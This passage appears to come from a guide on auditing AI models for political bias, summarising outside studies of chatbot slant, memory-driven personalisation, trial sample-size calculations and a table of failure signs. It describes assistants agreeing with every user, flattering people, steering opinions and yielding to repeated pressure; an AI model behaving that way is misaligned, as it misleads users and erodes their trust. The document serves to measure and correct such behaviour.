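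The company says it built the evaluation to both train and test its models. A model trained on test questions may improve only on those questions, so a team should keep some questions out of training and write new ones regularly.

OpenAI's evaluation leaves out web search, which can introduce its own slant. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. Claude relied on Wikipedia, and Grok often read the New York Times. A team should test its assistant with search turned on and record both the sources it retrieves and what it writes.

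### Why outside tests found more slant

In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of political bias in leading chatbots. ChatGPT showed a left-leaning bias 80% of the time (Wulfsohn, *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds*, Fox News, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning answers 43% of the time and presented both sides the other 57% (*Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, The Decoder). Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but still gave exclusively left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Gemini overwhelmingly offered both sides (*Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, Business Today, 2026).

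Two months earlier, Anthropic's models had scored 95% and 96% for even-handedness. Both results can be right, because the tests measured different things. An assistant may write equally good essays for either side on request and still give only one side's arguments when someone simply asks about a policy.

The Post's method also made one-sided answers more likely. It limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for two arguments. One critic repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and found that the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any formatting instructions. Some questions also assigned conservatives a view few of them hold, for example that the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Without such questions, the share fell to about 16%.

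Under stricter grading, however, about 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions in the rerun showed some preference for the left, usually after presenting both sides. So an assistant can pass a test for mentioning both sides and still favour one. Part of GPT-5.5's preference may come from questions where the evidence favours a position associated with the left, which is another reason to grade facts and values separately.

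The 30-word result also matters, because a voice assistant or a summary above search results may have to answer at about that length. Developers should test at the length their users will see.

The figures are even starker when models are forced to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a study of nearly 500 midterm races, in which researchers told two models to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the study used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

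Such a test can reveal a tendency without showing how often it affects ordinary answers. Political quizzes, which Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used to compare seven chatbots, have a similar limitation. Anthropic found that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week before the election. But these rare requests can matter. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to want help deciding in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. People may know little about those contests, so the test set should include questions about them.

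### How averages hid differences in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested more natural requests before Sweden's 2026 election. They combined 107 issues, nearly all of them policy proposals, with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and worded each request neutrally, positively or negatively. Six models produced 148,302 responses. Another model classified the usable ones on a scale from +2 (only the case for a proposal) to −2 (only the case against it).

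With neutral wording, GPT mostly wrote balanced or ambivalent text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok mostly gave only the supporting case on 50 issues, and DeepSeek did so on 38. No model mostly opposed any proposal. The wording may partly explain this, since the paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro.

The researchers found no clear preference for any party. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models on average, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. However, averages can hide differences on individual issues. Grok and Claude had nearly the same average distance from the Social Democrats (1.49 and 1.48), yet Grok differed sharply from the other models on some issues. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22, while the other five models averaged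 −0.03.

Averaging can also hide one-sided answers on a single issue. Grok averaged −0.46 on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, which looks like mild opposition. Of its 74 classified answers, 11 gave only the case for the proposal and 20 gave only the case against. About four in ten answers therefore presented one side, and which side depended on the task. A team should report the share of one-sided answers as well as the average.

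"Closest party" can also mislead because the party positions had no neutral value, only −2, −1, +1 and +2. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every issue and seem closest to whichever party had the mildest positions. Bruinsma and colleagues also relied on an automated classifier, and two human coders had not yet finished checking a sample of 540 responses.

### Why a fresh account is not enough

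The models in the Swedish study had no history with a user. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary use is different, because earlier questions and answers can affect later ones. A tester who asks about the minimum wage from a new account may get a different answer from the one a restaurant owner with two years of saved conversations would get.

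*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports a test in real accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts, each one twice with memory on and twice with memory off. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. They had two AI judges from different companies rate each answer's slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican), without showing the judges whether memory had been on.

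Two ChatGPT answers differed somewhat in slant even when both had memory off. When one had memory on, the difference was about 0.1 points larger on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what answers emphasised, and the sources and tone hardly changed. CITP describes these results as preliminary.

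The effect is small, but an ordinary audit could miss it no matter how large it became. If the answers Democrats get shift towards Democratic views and the answers Republicans get shift equally far towards Republican views, each person gets a little more of what they already believe, but the average across all users doesn't change.

Before release, a developer can test whether a user's history changes the assistant's answers by creating accounts with different invented histories, such as those of a restaurant owner, a union organiser and a student who never mentions politics. The developer then asks the same neutral question several times from each account. If answers differ more between accounts than between repeats in one account, the history is affecting them. A difference in facts or in the range of views is a fault. Turning memory off isn't a complete control because models can often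 still access a user's name and approximate location, according to CITP.

### Showing that trust has not fallen too far

In the second stage, the team randomly assigns people to the new design or to a plain, accurate assistant and compares their ratings.

An ordinary statistical test checks whether two averages differ. If it finds no significant difference, the team may conclude that the new design does not reduce trust, but a small trial can easily miss a real loss. A *non-inferiority test* starts from the assumption that the new design loses an unacceptable amount of trust, and the team keeps that assumption unless the data provide strong evidence against it.

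Suppose people rate "truthful" on a seven-point scale, and the team decides beforehand to accept a loss of less than 0.2 points. The test compares two hypotheses:

$$H_0: \mu_{\text{plain}} - \mu_{\text{new}} \ge 0.2 \qquad\qquad H_1: \mu_{\text{plain}} - \mu_{\text{new}} < 0.2$$

Here *μ* is the average rating that each assistant would get from the whole population of users. The number of people needed for each version is

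$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.95} + z_{0.80})^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times (1.645 + 0.842)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 198$$

The standard deviation *σ* measures how much ratings vary between people, and 0.8 is an assumption that a pilot study should check. *Δ* is the largest acceptable loss of trust, 0.2 points. The value 1.645 gives a design that loses exactly that much at most a 5% chance of passing, and 0.842 gives a design that loses no trust an 80% chance. The trial therefore needs 396 people to finish it, and must start with more to allow for dropouts.

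With 198 people per version, the margin of error for this test is about 0.13 points. If measured trust is 0.05 points lower with the new design, the true loss could plausibly be as high as 0.18, so the design passes. If measured trust is 0.12 points lower, the true loss could be as high as 0.25, so the design fails. An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in either case.

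The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | People per version |
|---|---|
| None | 198 |
| The team accepts a loss of up to 0.3 points | 88 |
| Ratings vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.2 | 446 |
| The new design really does lose 0.1 points | 792 |

The last row is probably the most realistic for an assistant that contradicts people. A team that assumes no loss when planning its test will often reject a design whose true loss is acceptable.

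Many published experiments were designed to look for differences and are too small to rule out a small loss of trust. The next table shows the smallest loss each could have ruled out with 80% power, assuming the same scale, ratings that varied by 0.8 points and no real loss.

| Experiment | People per version | Smallest loss it could rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, three chatbot stances | About 28 | 0.53 |
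| Naveed and Fain, four levels of agreement | 50 | 0.40 |
| Sun and Wang, flattery and agreement | 56 | 0.38 |
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | About 400 | 0.14 |

Having each person rate both versions would reduce the number of people needed. If the two ratings had a correlation of 0.5, about 99 people would be enough. But these people could compare the versions directly, which ordinary users can't do.

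A careless trial makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass, because anything that hides differences between the versions makes them look more alike. Suppose the new design lowers trust by 0.3 points among people who see a counterargument, but half the participants ask only for recipes and never see one. The average loss is then 0.15 points, which is within the test's limit. The team should give everyone in both groups contested questions to discuss and follow up with people who leave early.

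### What else to measure

The same trial should also measure what users know, how sure they are, what they do later, and whether they rely on the assistant more when it is right than when it is wrong.

**Accuracy and certainty.** For claims with a known answer, participants can estimate the probability that each is true before and after the conversation. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false), so lower is better. Someone who is 90% sure of the false claim that recent warming is mostly natural scores 0.9² = 0.81, and if they are 40% sure afterwards, they score 0.16. The score improves when people become more certain of true claims or less certain of false ones, so it is a better measure than counting every fall in certainty as a success. It doesn't apply to value judgements.

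To test whether participants remember the other side's case, the team can ask them a week later to write the best case against their own view, then have people who hold the opposing view judge the results without knowing who wrote them. Anthropic wants Claude to pass this kind of test, called an "Ideological Turing Test".

Counting how many users actually return after several weeks takes a larger trial than asking whether they intend to. If 60% of users normally come back within a month and the team will accept a fall of up to five percentage points, the trial needs about 1,190 people per version. Most university researchers can't find that many people, though a company with a popular assistant easily can.

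**Results by political group.** An average can hide one side's loss of trust. Suppose trust falls by 0.02 points among supporters of a higher minimum wage and by 0.18 among opponents. With 269 people from each side using each version, or 1,076 in total, the design passes overall, with an average loss of 0.10 and an upper limit of 0.18. It fails among opponents, where the upper limit is 0.29. With these group sizes, a design that loses no trust has an 80% chance of passing on both sides. The formula's original 198 people per group would give it only a 64% chance, because it has to pass on each side separately.

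Opinions need the same breakdown. Researchers at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal-biased, conservative-biased or ordinary version of ChatGPT. In both parties, people who used a biased version leaned towards its bias, so a team can't assume that users will notice and resist a slant against their own side. Asking users to rate slant is still useful, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a simple change to a model's instructions changed these ratings.

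### Signs of failure and what to change

A failed trial is most useful when the pattern of results suggests a cause. The signs below are inferences from the experiments and audits, so a team should treat each as a starting point for investigation.

| Failure | Signs | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with everyone | The assistant says yes to both halves of a pair of leading questions | Have it list the main views on a neutral version of the question before it replies |
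| Political slant | Most failed pairs favour one side, or trust falls in one political group | Look for missing views, loaded words and one-sided search results |
| False balance | Users think experts are more divided on a settled fact, even if trust rises | Remove the second side and add a weight-of-evidence statement |
| Vagueness | Trust holds, but users can't describe the other side's case | Replace general remarks with specific facts |
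| Nagging | Users leave after unrequested counterarguments or turn them off | Volunteer fewer, and put them after the answer |
| Coldness | Ratings for respect fall much further than ratings for truthfulness | Keep the content and change the tone |
| Steering on values | Opinions on the death penalty move in one direction on average | Compare the emphasis and evidence given to each side |
| Giving way | The first answer is sound and the fifth is not | Instruct it to change its answer only for new facts or better arguments, and train it on long conversations |
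| Slant from memory | Facts or views differ between accounts with different histories | Stop it from using saved information to select political content |
| Unwarranted trust | Users follow its advice as often when it is wrong as when it is right | Correct the errors, cite sources and make uncertainty specific |

Fixing one problem can cause another. Shortening answers to reduce nagging may make them one-sided, as in the Post's 30-word test, and adding warmth to correct coldness may bring back the flattery. After each change, the team should rerun all the automated tests, including those the previous version passed, and repeat the user trial with new participants before release.
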